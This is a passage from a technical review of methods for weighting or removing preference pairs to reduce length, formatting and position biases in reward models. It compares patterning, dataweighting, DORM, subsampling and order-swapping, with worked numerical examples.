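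These experiments show the value of knowing which labels are biased, but not that the constant belongs inside the logistic function, since they didn't test outer weights or deletion. The benefit also depended on the judge's accuracy. The method improved on the fixed constant by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a noisy judge, because the constants still separated the labels in the right direction on average when added noise cut the judge's accuracy to 57%. But they didn't retrain a model with those noisier constants.

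Length would be a harder case, because a judge that favors long answers, as the annotators do, would give low bias scores to the labels that need correcting.

### Patterning

Both kinds of weight so far require somebody to name the bias in advance. Patterning, a method from Wang and colleagues, requires only a benchmark on which the bias affects the score. They used it to repair their 9-billion-parameter reward model, a version of Gemma 2 trained on the Skywork preference data. They first dropped 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two responses identical, leaving 74,508. The method has five steps:

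1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Continue training with added random noise, and save 400 slightly different versions of the model, all close to the original.
3. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and the loss on each split of RM-Bench. From these, calculate how each benchmark loss would respond if one pair had more weight.
4. Choose a desired change in the benchmark losses, and solve for the weights that would produce it.
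5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The quantity in the third step is the susceptibility of benchmark loss $i$ to pair $j$,

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - \bar\ell\,\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the benchmark loss, $\ell_j$ is the loss of the pair and $\bar\ell$ is the average training loss. The covariance runs over the saved versions. Suppose that versions with an unusually low loss on a certain pair also tend to do well on the Hard split. More weight on that pair would favor such versions and lower the Hard loss, so the susceptibility is negative. Influence functions estimate much the same thing without the random samples.

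For the fourth step, collect the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$ with one row per benchmark loss and one column per pair, and write $d\mu$ for the desired changes. The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j, \qquad \chi^{\dagger} = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A miniature dataset of four pairs shows how this works. Let the desired change be an increase of 1 in the Easy loss and a decrease of 1 in the Hard loss, with $\alpha$ = 1.

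| Pair | Susceptibility of Easy loss | Susceptibility of Hard loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer beat a short correct one | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Short correct answer beat a padded one | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Correct answer beat a wrong one of equal length | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer beat a correct one of equal length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight of the pair that teaches a preference for padding falls from 1 to 0.5, and the weight of the counterexample rises from 1 to 1.5. The other two pairs keep a weight of 1 because they move both losses in the same direction, even though one of them is mislabeled.

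With three benchmark losses and 74,508 weights, many sets of weights would produce the same change. The formula gives the set with the smallest total squared deviation from 1. Since the total weight stays fixed, this is also the set with the largest effective sample size.

Wang and colleagues aimed for changes of 2, −1 and −2 in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. They chose to raise the Easy loss because relying on style helps there. The calculation is accurate only for small changes. At the strength they used, it would predict a drop in the Hard loss about as large as the loss itself. It can therefore show in which direction to change the weights, but the strength has to be found by trial and error. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, and retraining treated those pairs as if their labels were reversed.

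### What the weights changed

Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard subset but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy and by 1.5 points on Normal. The gap between Easy and Hard, which measures reliance on style, shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy also fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, a test of general ability whose prompts appear in neither RM-Bench nor the training data.

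The averages hide large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Easy, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The gap closed completely in chat but did not change in code. The original model scored only 52% on the Normal comparisons for code, barely better than guessing, so it may have relied on little besides style.

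The gain on Hard is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from the same RM-Bench prompts they used for the final test. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features in a finished reward model without retraining, gives a rough idea of how much this overlap helps. On one model, it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points when its developers found the features with independent examples, and by 13.2 points when they used examples from RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is a better check on patterning but not a fully independent one, since Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the target and the strength. They also didn't train a policy on the new reward, so nobody knows whether the policy's answers would be shorter or better.

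Of the surface features examined, length was the most closely related to the weights. Still, the correlation between a pair's weight and the number of extra words in its chosen response was only −0.23, so length accounts for about 5% of the variation in the weights. Lists, headings and capitalized words had weaker correlations, which nearly vanished among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words. The weights therefore corrected mainly for length, although RM-Bench also varies formatting.

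Wang and colleagues don't give an effective sample size, but one can calculate a lower bound from the mean of the weights, 0.966, and their standard deviation, 0.563:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{74{,}508}{1 + (0.563/0.966)^2} \approx 55{,}600$$

This is 75% of the pairs, about what balancing weights would keep if the longer response had won 75% of the time. It is a lower bound because reversing a label turns a negative weight positive, which raises the total weight but does not change the squared weights. The formula also counts the roughly 3,900 reversed pairs like any others, though many of their original labels were presumably right.

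### Weights based on length alone

If the weights correct mainly for length, a word count might do the same job for almost nothing. Wang and colleagues tried this in a single run. They took the number of extra words in each chosen response and expressed it in standard deviations from the average, $\zeta$. For pairs with $\zeta$ between −1 and 1, they set the weight to

$$\rho = 0.966 - 2.47\,\zeta$$

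and they gave all other pairs a weight of 1. They chose the slope to match the scale of the patterning weights.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights overcorrected. The reward model went from favoring the more elaborate response to favoring the plainer one, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points.

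The size of the weights probably explains much of this. They range from 3.4 for pairs with an unusually short chosen response to −1.5 for pairs with an unusually long one, and turn negative at $\zeta$ = 0.39. If the retraining handled negative weights as before, it reversed the label of every pair with $\zeta$ between 0.39 and 1. The balancing weights in the running example stay much closer to 1.

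Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the slope and that a gentler one might work. As a crude estimate, if every score changes in proportion to the slope, a slope about two-fifths as steep would match patterning's gain on Hard but lower the RewardBench 2 score by 3.8 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. The actual drop might well be smaller, because hardly any weights would be negative at that slope. The experiment rules out one aggressive length rule but doesn't show how well ordinary balancing weights would do.

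### The short refusals

Patterning hurt accuracy most on harmless requests that look harmful, where Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. RM-Bench has 157 such prompts, including one about how to kill an enemy in a video game. A reward model is correct on these when it scores the helpful response above the refusal. A policy trained with a reward model that does this barely more often than chance would probably refuse many reasonable requests.

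To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the training data for similar pairs, using phrases such as "I cannot help" to detect refusals.

| Kind of pair | Number | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Chosen response over twice as long, rejected response not a refusal | 10,153 | 0.56 |
| Chosen response over twice as long, rejected response a refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 |
| Chosen response no longer than the rejected refusal | 767 | 1.07 |

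The 2,112 pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal lost most of their weight. Judging by pairs with similar lengths but no refusal, length alone explains a little under 60% of the reduction. The weight was negative for 27% of the pairs, so retraining treated the refusal as the better response in nearly 600 cases. Almost all of these pairs came from the harmless requests with a suspicious framing in WildGuard, a safety dataset.

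Wang and colleagues then set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the others unchanged and retrained. Easy accuracy on the harmless requests rose from 52.2% to 83.0%. Overall accuracy on Hard did not fall (57.0% against 56.6%), and RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at 76.0%. Reducing the weight of these pairs, fewer than 3% of the total, had caused about two-thirds of the accuracy loss on harmless requests without improving the debiasing overall.

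The target was flawed because it included a higher loss on the Easy split, where the right response is also the more elaborate one. That split includes pairs in which a full answer rightly beats a refusal, and these pairs made the target harder to reach. A benchmark can define a bias without anyone naming it, but the definition then includes every case in which the supposed bias gives the right answer.

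### A finer target

Wang and colleagues also tried a target with fifteen losses, one for each split in each of the five subjects. In every subject, it raised the Easy loss, lowered the Hard loss by the same amount and held the Normal loss steady.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Harmless requests, Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
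| Three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Three losses, refusal pairs reset to 1 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% | 73.1% |

The finer target protected the harmless requests without manual correction and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it improved accuracy on Hard less than the coarser target did, and it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, three times as much as the coarser target.

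It also lost more of the data. The weights had a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.92, so the same calculation gives an effective sample size of at least 33,000, or 44% of the pairs. The share of negative weights rose from 5.3% to 18.1%, which is about 13,500 pairs. Some of the reductions look unwise. Weights fell throughout Magpie Ultra, a group of 22,624 pairs that makes up nearly a third of the dataset. Its chosen responses came from a model trained to follow instructions and its rejected ones from a model without that training. More weight on these pairs would have lowered most of the fifteen losses, but their weights were reduced because they helped on Easy more than on Hard. This reduction may be one reason for the lower score on RewardBench 2.

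A milder version of the three-loss target may be the better tradeoff. With less than half the strength and slightly different proportions, it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points, nearly as much as the finer target, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.2. However, Easy accuracy on the harmless requests still fell by 24.9 points in a single run.

### Cost and reuse

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another full training run. To get more use from that computation, Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three others. The table shows changes in percentage points from each model's baseline.

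| Model | Three losses: Hard | Three losses: RewardBench 2 | Fifteen losses: Hard | Fifteen losses: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights work about as well on a model three times the size. A developer could presumably save most of the compute by calculating them on a small model.

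The weights helped little on Llama, and the finer weights were harmful overall. This is evidence against the idea that the weights reflect only a flaw in the data, since Llama could have learned the same flaw. The weights seem to depend partly on how a model family learns from the pairs, or on the training settings, which also differed.

### Weights aimed at data quality

Other methods learn weights to make a reward model more accurate on data the developer trusts. In dataweighting, a method from Driss and colleagues, all weights start at 1. The reward model trains on the weighted pairs, typically for a tenth of a normal run. The algorithm then works backwards through those training steps to find how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on a small target set, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. It repeats this over several full runs. Unlike patterning, which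 measures the effects once, around a finished model, dataweighting keeps measuring them as the weights change.

With the 155,577 Arena preferences as training data and 6,796 pairs from science, mathematics and coding as the target, dataweighting lowered the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. The starting loss was close to the 0.693 that random guessing gives. When Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, their weights drifted downwards. The method uses less compute than patterning, though the models are hard to compare. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it took 49 to 58 GPU-hours to reach results that no method using less compute in the comparison matched.

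Weights for individual pairs can't be applied to data that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a simple rule with 4,609 parameters, which computes a weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. It performed about as well as individual weights, and it still helped on new pairs and on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Reweighting can overfit the target set, however. With a target of 3,000 expert-level pairs, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the target set.

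None of this shows that data weighting reduces a specific bias. Driss and colleagues examined length only in the subsets that rival selection methods kept, and they note that this doesn't measure how much the trained models rely on it. Still, their results show that a method that optimizes for a target can create a strong length bias of its own. In the 10% of pairs that one influence-based method rated most useful for the target, the shorter response was preferred 80.6% of the time, twice its share in the full set. A model trained on that subset had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing.

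Driss and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that choosing training examples by their effect on a target set can remove a systematic labeling error that fine-tuning on the same target set would leave behind. The proof assumes that the target labels are free of the error and that enough of the training labels are too. A biased target set would skew the selection, as it does in influence-based deletion. The method accepts any differentiable target, so a developer could use RM-Bench's Hard loss as the target, though Driss and colleagues did not try this.

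*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets initial weights from a guess about label quality and adjusts them using a trusted validation set. Its reward model predicts ratings instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. The method runs this model several times on each example with random parts switched off. Let $u$ be the variance of the predictions and $q$ the distance between the label and the average prediction, relative to the spread of the predictions. The initial weight is $\exp(u - \gamma q)$, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Further training adjusts the weights to lower the validation loss, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values.

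Trained on 50,000 examples, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as models trained on ten times as much data. In a separate comparison of the components, accuracy was 85.3% without weights, 86.4% with the initial weights alone, 89.1% with the validation step alone and 90.2% with both. Most of the gain came from the validation step. The initial weights tend to be lowest for counterexamples, which a biased model confidently misjudges.

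DORM can't do much about length bias within a dataset, because it weights whole data sources instead of individual pairs. Its experiments don't measure length or formatting bias. The clearest hint of how it affects these biases is its treatment of OffsetBias, a collection of pairs designed to counter the biases of judge models. In one pair, a single sentence on reducing water pollution is preferred to a long, formatted list about air pollution. During training, DORM cut the collection's weight from 0.16 to 0.06, while patterning with the finer target gave it more weight than average. Pairs like these raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, which was the aim of patterning, but they may do little for accuracy on a validation set where the longer answer is usually preferred.

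## Whether weighting can replace removal in large networks

In theory, weighting is better than removal because it keeps every pair, and its effective sample size is up to twice that of random removal. This assumes that the weights are right, that training responds to them, and that the extra majority pairs teach the model something about quality. The second assumption is probably the weakest. A network that can fit every pair can reach a very low loss under any positive weights, and in experiments with image classifiers, such networks still relied on the spurious feature despite the weighting.

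### Whether the weights are right

Balancing weights and random removal aim for the same even split, so if that target is wrong, both overshoot by the same amount.

Weights for individual pairs are harder to get right than weights for whole groups, which need only a count. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) weight each pair by the probability that its label reports the true preference, and they prove a limit on how accurately anyone can judge whether a label is correct. Someone who knows a pair's true margin $d$ and considers a reversed label as likely as a correct one will still misjudge a single label at a rate of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 12% at a margin of 2. A rule that deletes suspicious pairs one at a time faces the same limit, so the limit favors neither weighting nor removal.

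### A small example with private parameters

If the longer response wins three of four pairs and the shorter wins one, a model whose only input is which response is longer learns a length bonus of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Weighting each of the three pairs by 2/3 and the other by 2 reduces that bonus to zero.

If the model also has a separate parameter $u_i$ for each pair, which raises that pair's margin and no other, the margin is $b + u_i$ when the longer response won and $-b + u_i$ when the shorter one did. The model can then rank all four pairs correctly by arbitrarily large margins, so the loss can approach zero under any positive weights. A large network can approximate these parameters by relying on wording that occurs in only one pair.

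Many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent favors a particular one. In the long run, the parameters approach the proportions that give every pair a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squares. Here that means minimizing

$$b^2 + 3(1-b)^2 + (1+b)^2$$

which gives $b$ = 0.4. The weights appear nowhere in this expression. As Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution whenever a linear model can separate the data. Removing two of the three majority pairs does change the expression, and its minimum moves to $b$ = 0. On a new pair no private parameter applies, so a model with a positive $b$ prefers the longer response every time.

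The weights fade because the loss has an exponential tail. At a large margin $m$, the slope of a pair's weighted loss is about $w e^{-m}$, which equals $e^{-(m - \log w)}$. Tripling the weight of a pair therefore has the same effect as asking for log 3 = 1.10 more margin. That matters when margins are around 1 but not when they are around 100. In the four-pair example, the length bonus settles at about 0.4m + 0.51 without weights and 0.4m − 0.15 with them, where $m$ is the margin of the counterexample pair:

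| Margin of the counterexample | Bonus without weights | Bonus with balancing weights | Bonus after removing two majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.51 | 7.85 | 0 |
| 100 | 40.51 | 39.85 | 0 |

Early in training, the weights work as intended. On the first step of gradient descent from zero, the gradients from the three majority pairs and the one counterexample cancel, so the bonus stays at zero.

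A constant inside the logistic function has a lasting effect, but the direction of that effect depends on the model. In a length-only model, a constant of 1/3 on the majority pairs removes the bonus. With private parameters, the same constant triples the margin those pairs need and raises the long-run bonus from 0.4 to 1.6. A developer who uses such constants has even more reason to stop training early.

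Ordinary weights also keep their effect when the same comparison appears with both labels, because no private parameter can satisfy both. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the formula. If a share $q$ of the labels favors one response, and labels for and against it have weights $g^+$ and $g^-$, the best margin is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

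Suppose ten people judge one pair and six pick the longer response. With the weights from the running example, 0.83 for each of those six labels and 1.25 for each of the other four, both sides have a total weight of about 5, so the best margin is zero, however large the network. Collecting several labels per pair and keeping them separate, instead of taking a majority vote, therefore preserves the effect of the weights.

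### Experiments with image and text classifiers

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reported that in networks trained without regularization, the effect of the weights shrank with each pass over the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why this happens once a model can separate its training data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), a penalty on large parameters partly restored the effect in the 2018 experiments. This fits the example above, since such a penalty stops the margins from growing.

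Sagawa and colleagues published the best-known comparison with removal in 2020. One of their tasks was to identify blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hardly any of the men are blond. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair color and gender, and used the error rate in the worst group to measure how much a model relied on gender. They then trained networks of increasing width with weights that gave each group equal influence. The narrowest network couldn't fit all the training photographs and had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wide networks fitted every training photograph, including all the blond men, but their worst-group error on new photographs exceeded 60%.

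They then cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A wide network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for a wide network trained without the cut. People often compare the 15.1% with the 25.6% instead, but those two networks differ in size as well as in method.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. A network that predicts hair color from gender has to memorize only the exceptions, such as blond men, while one that uses the hair itself has to memorize every photograph in which the color is hard to make out. Most of those photographs belong to the majority groups, so removing majority photographs leaves the second network with fewer examples to memorize, whereas weighting leaves the number unchanged.

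Simulations with 3,000 data points support this. When 90% of the points followed the spurious pattern, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models leveled off around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did no worse than small ones when the spurious feature was a noisier signal than the real one.

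Weighting did better in later experiments. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared the methods on two image tasks and two text tasks, trying 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four tasks. For the last column, they chose only among models with weak regularization and no early stopping.

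| Training data | Best settings | Weak regularization, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Balanced by weighting | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Balanced by subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Weighting nearly tied with subsampling when it was carefully tuned, but without that tuning its advantage over unbalanced training shrank to 2.3 points. Idrissi and colleagues say that weighting works "only when early-stopping the training process carefully", but they are describing an artificial example with 1,200 noise features, not the four benchmarks.

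Their weighting also resembled removal. They drew minority examples more often, with replacement, instead of multiplying the loss. Training for the best weighted model on CelebA stopped so early that it had used only about 44% of the majority photographs.

### When discarding data provably helps

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, prove that subsampling can beat training on all the data. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that separates its training data with the widest possible margin. The groups have the same distribution apart from a shift in the mean, and the majority groups are much larger. The result depends critically on extreme values moving outward as a sample grows, as they do for a bell curve. The most extreme examples determine the classifier's boundary, and those in a large group tend to lie further out,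 so they push the boundary away from where it should be. Subsampling the groups to equal size removes this imbalance.

If the values have a fixed limit, as in a uniform distribution, the extremes of a large sample are no farther out than those of a moderately large one. Training on all the data then approaches the right classifier, so discarding data doesn't help.

The theorem compares subsampling with unweighted training. It applies to weighting only because weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same widest-margin solution. It also needs a severe imbalance, because the gap between the extremes of the large and small groups must exceed twice the shift that the spurious feature causes. With 10,000 and 100 draws from a normal distribution, the largest values differ by about 1.3 standard deviations on average, but with 6,000 and 4,000 draws they differ by only about 0.1. At the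 tilt of the running example, the theorem would therefore cover only a feature with a negligible effect, one that shifts the groups by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

### What carries over to preference pairs

The fading effect carries over to the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the logistic loss applied to a difference in scores. The loss therefore also has an exponential tail, and a weight still amounts to adding a constant to the margin. The same holds for DPO.

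The damage is probably smaller in preference data than in CelebA, because the shorter response wins about 40% of preference pairs, whereas blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA. If the four-pair example grows to 6,000 majority pairs and 4,000 counterexamples, the long-run length bonus is 0.2 times the margin of a training pair. With 9,000 and 1,000, it is 0.8 times the margin. These figures depend on how easily the network can memorize compared with how easily it can detect length, so only the trend is reliable: the bonus grows as counterexamples become rarer. Preference data could still be as lopsided as CelebA for a rare pattern, such as answers ten times as long as their rivals.

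Fitting every pair is also less attractive when many labels are wrong. Preference labels are less settled than the label on a photograph of a blond man, because they depend on annotators' taste and how much they rush. A reward model that fits them all has memorized the mistakes, so developers already have a reason to stop training earlier. They can also choose when to stop more easily than researchers who need people to label the groups, because a program can count words and report accuracy separately for pairs won by the shorter response.

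### Reward models that see each pair once

The usual reply to the objection is that reward models don't train long enough for the weights' effect to fade. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, supports this most directly. Cohere's reward models memorized so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data, so the company trained them for one pass over about 4 million examples and then moved to a separate set of about 350,000 better ones.

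Theory for simplified models also indicates that weights take effect early in training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyzes a reward model that is a table with one score per response. After one step of gradient descent from equal scores, the gap between two scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). If the two entries are "longer" and "shorter", their net wins in the running example are 2,000 and −2,000. Balancing weights make both zero, so the first step creates no preference for length.

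Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, followed the process over more steps by training a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without weights, so the weights change only the order of learning. However, the experiment tested rare classes rather than a spurious feature, and a reward model might learn length early for other reasons, such as how easy it is to detect.

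Evidence from an actual reward model is encouraging but confounded. Wang and colleagues used patterning to compute weights that substantially changed a 9-billion-parameter model in a single pass. But some of the weights were negative, which reversed labels, and this changes the long-run solution in a way that positive weights can't.

Training for a single pass is not universal either. Luo and colleagues trained a policy on their pairs for two passes. Singhal and colleagues usually trained their reward models for one or two, and found that training on some of their altered datasets took longer to converge. After five passes, accuracy on held-out pairs hadn't dropped significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse that Cohere saw. Singhal's group and Cohere used different models and data, so the number of passes alone is a poor guide to whether a network has begun to memorize.

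Even one pass can involve repetition. If a dataset turns four graded responses into six pairs, the network sees each response three times, and near-duplicate prompts add to the repetition. A gap between the model's ranking accuracy on training pairs and on held-out pairs would be a more direct sign of overfitting than the number of passes.

### Whether the extra majority pairs teach quality

Even if training responds to the weights, weighting is worthwhile only if the pairs that removal would discard contain something useful. In the image benchmarks, the discarded examples apparently contained very little. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83% on CelebA and from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Idrissi and colleagues trained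 the whole network on balanced subsamples alone and reached 85.6% and 89.1% on the same two benchmarks. The setups differ in detail, but access to the full dataset brought no visible gain. Both groups started from networks pretrained on a large general image collection, much as reward models start from trained language models.

The evidence on preference pairs is mixed. Randomly removing pairs from UltraFeedback did little harm to a policy, but reward models lost accuracy when Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, and it remains unclear why. Weighting has its clearest advantage over removal when a fact or distinction appears in only a few pairs.

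As a compromise, a developer could train the network on all the pairs and then retrain its last layer on a balanced set, since a reward model also ends in a layer that turns internal features into a score. The retraining should use pairs the network hasn't seen, because memorized pairs would already be easy to separate. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested last-layer retraining only on images.

### Direct comparisons on preference data

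A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares subsampling and weighting on the same preference data for a spurious feature such as length. The closest is *DA-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images. It reduces the influence of easy pairs, in which the chosen response is obviously better. The method uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is, then puts a factor between 1 and 2 inside the logistic function. *DA-DPO* compares this with deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs. All versions started from the same 180,000 pairs and the same 7-billion-parameter model, and were trained for one pass.

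SeedBench and GQA test general understanding of images, while AMBER and POPE test whether the model reports things that aren't in the image. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Training | SeedBench | GQA | AMBER | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary DPO | 57.7 | 45.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Easiest 10% removed | 50.3 | 53.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| Easiest 25% removed | 51.1 | 53.3 | 85.8 | 84.3 |
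| Easiest 50% removed | 52.2 | 56.3 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| All pairs, weighted | 64.8 | 59.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

Weighting clearly did better than removal on general understanding, and the methods differed little on the other two tests. *DA-DPO* attributes the weaker results of removal to lost variety in the data, but removing half the pairs did better than removing a tenth on all four tests in the table, which fits poorly with that explanation. The result shows that weighting can beat removal when training lasts one pass, but not what would happen with a length bias or with an ordinary weight outside the logistic function.

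A better test would train reward models on four versions of one tilted dataset: unchanged, with positive balancing weights, subsampled to an even split, and cut at random to the size of the subsample. All four models would train for the same number of updates, up to ten passes' worth. The researchers would regularly record each model's accuracy on the training pairs and its preference for length on pairs with matched content. If memorization cancels the effect of the weights, the weighted model's length preference should rise towards that of the model trained on unchanged data as training accuracy nears 100%, while the subsampled model's length preference stays the same. If the weighted and subsampled models have the same length preference after one pass, and the weighted model is more accurate on matched pairs, then weighting can replace removal for developers who stop after one pass. Repeating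 the experiment with a 90:10 split would show whether the weights stay effective only because the tilt in ordinary preference data is mild.

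## Reversing the order in which responses are shown

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. It can affect any judge that sees two responses side by side, whether a person or a language model. One measure is the net first-slot preference between two equally good responses:

$$D = P(\text{first chosen}) - P(\text{second chosen})$$

$D$ is 0 for a judge that ignores position, 1 for a judge that always picks the first response and −1 for one that always picks the second. Developers vary the order in three ways:

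- **Random order.** The judge sees each pair once, and a coin toss decides which response comes first. Single labels can still be wrong, but the errors favor neither response on average.
- **Both orders.** The judge sees each pair twice. If the same response wins both times, the label is consistent.
- **Order augmentation.** A developer who trains a model to compare two responses includes each training pair in both orders, so the slot doesn't predict the answer.

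The winning response stays the winner when it moves to the other slot, unlike in label reversal.

### What changing the order can't correct

Swapping the order of the two responses has no effect on the reward models discussed so far, because they score each response separately. The margin and the loss are the same whichever response the file lists first, so adding a reversed copy of every pair would only count each pair twice.

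Position bias can still reach a reward model through the labels. If the order was random, the bias adds noise to them. But if the dataset's builders always put a new model's answers first, a judge that favors the first slot will favor everything typical of the new model, including its length and formatting. The reward model would then learn to treat those features as signs of quality.

Swapping the order also can't remove a bias toward length or formatting, because those features move with the response. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick it in both orders, so the label will look consistent. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five language models on pairs that should have been judged ties. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the response with the feature minus the share against it. Scores for Markdown formatting ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. When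 each pair was judged in both orders, and a tie was recorded if the verdicts disagreed, these scores changed by no more than 0.06. Scores for length changed by no more than 0.16.

Keeping only consistent labels can strengthen a length bias, because it removes position noise that was diluting the bias. Suppose that position decided 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example, under a random order. The longer response would have won about 1,500 of them, and 4,500 of the other 7,000. Dropping the 3,000 pairs raises the longer response's win rate from 60% to 64%, and the bonus that a length-only model learns from 0.41 to 0.59.

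### One order or two

Judging every pair twice doubles the cost, and the extra money could pay for new pairs instead. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs, a judge always picks the first response on a fixed 30% and decides by content on the rest.

When the judge sees each pair once, in random order, position determines 3,000 of the 10,000 labels. Half of those, or 15% of all labels, differ from the verdict the judge would have reached on content. Showing each pair in both orders takes 20,000 judgments. The two verdicts conflict on 3,000 pairs, which leaves 7,000 consistent labels, none of them due to position.

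To compare the two, consider one kind of comparison, such as answers with a worked example against answers without one. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge prefers the worked example on content. A label from a single random order favors it with probability

$$P = 0.7\,p + 0.15$$

and that label's Fisher information about $p$ is

$$\frac{(dP/dp)^2}{P(1-P)} = \frac{0.49}{P(1-P)}$$

A label from a judge without position bias carries $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ of Fisher information about $p$. When preferences are nearly even, $P(1-P)$ and $p(1-p)$ are both about 0.25, so the random-order label carries 0.49 times as much information as a clean one. Judging in both orders gives a clean label for 70% of pairs, or 0.70 clean labels per pair, but only 0.35 per judgment because each pair is judged twice.

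| | One random order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs covered by 20,000 judgments | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels kept | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Labels that contradict content | 3,000 | 0 |
| Worth in clean labels | 9,800 | 7,000 |

If the developer has only 10,000 pairs and can't get more, showing each pair in both orders becomes the better choice. It yields the equivalent of 7,000 clean labels, compared with 4,900 from showing each pair in one order.

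For a judge that follows position on a share $f$ of the pairs, one random order is worth $(1-f)^2$ per judgment and both orders $(1-f)/2$. Both orders win when

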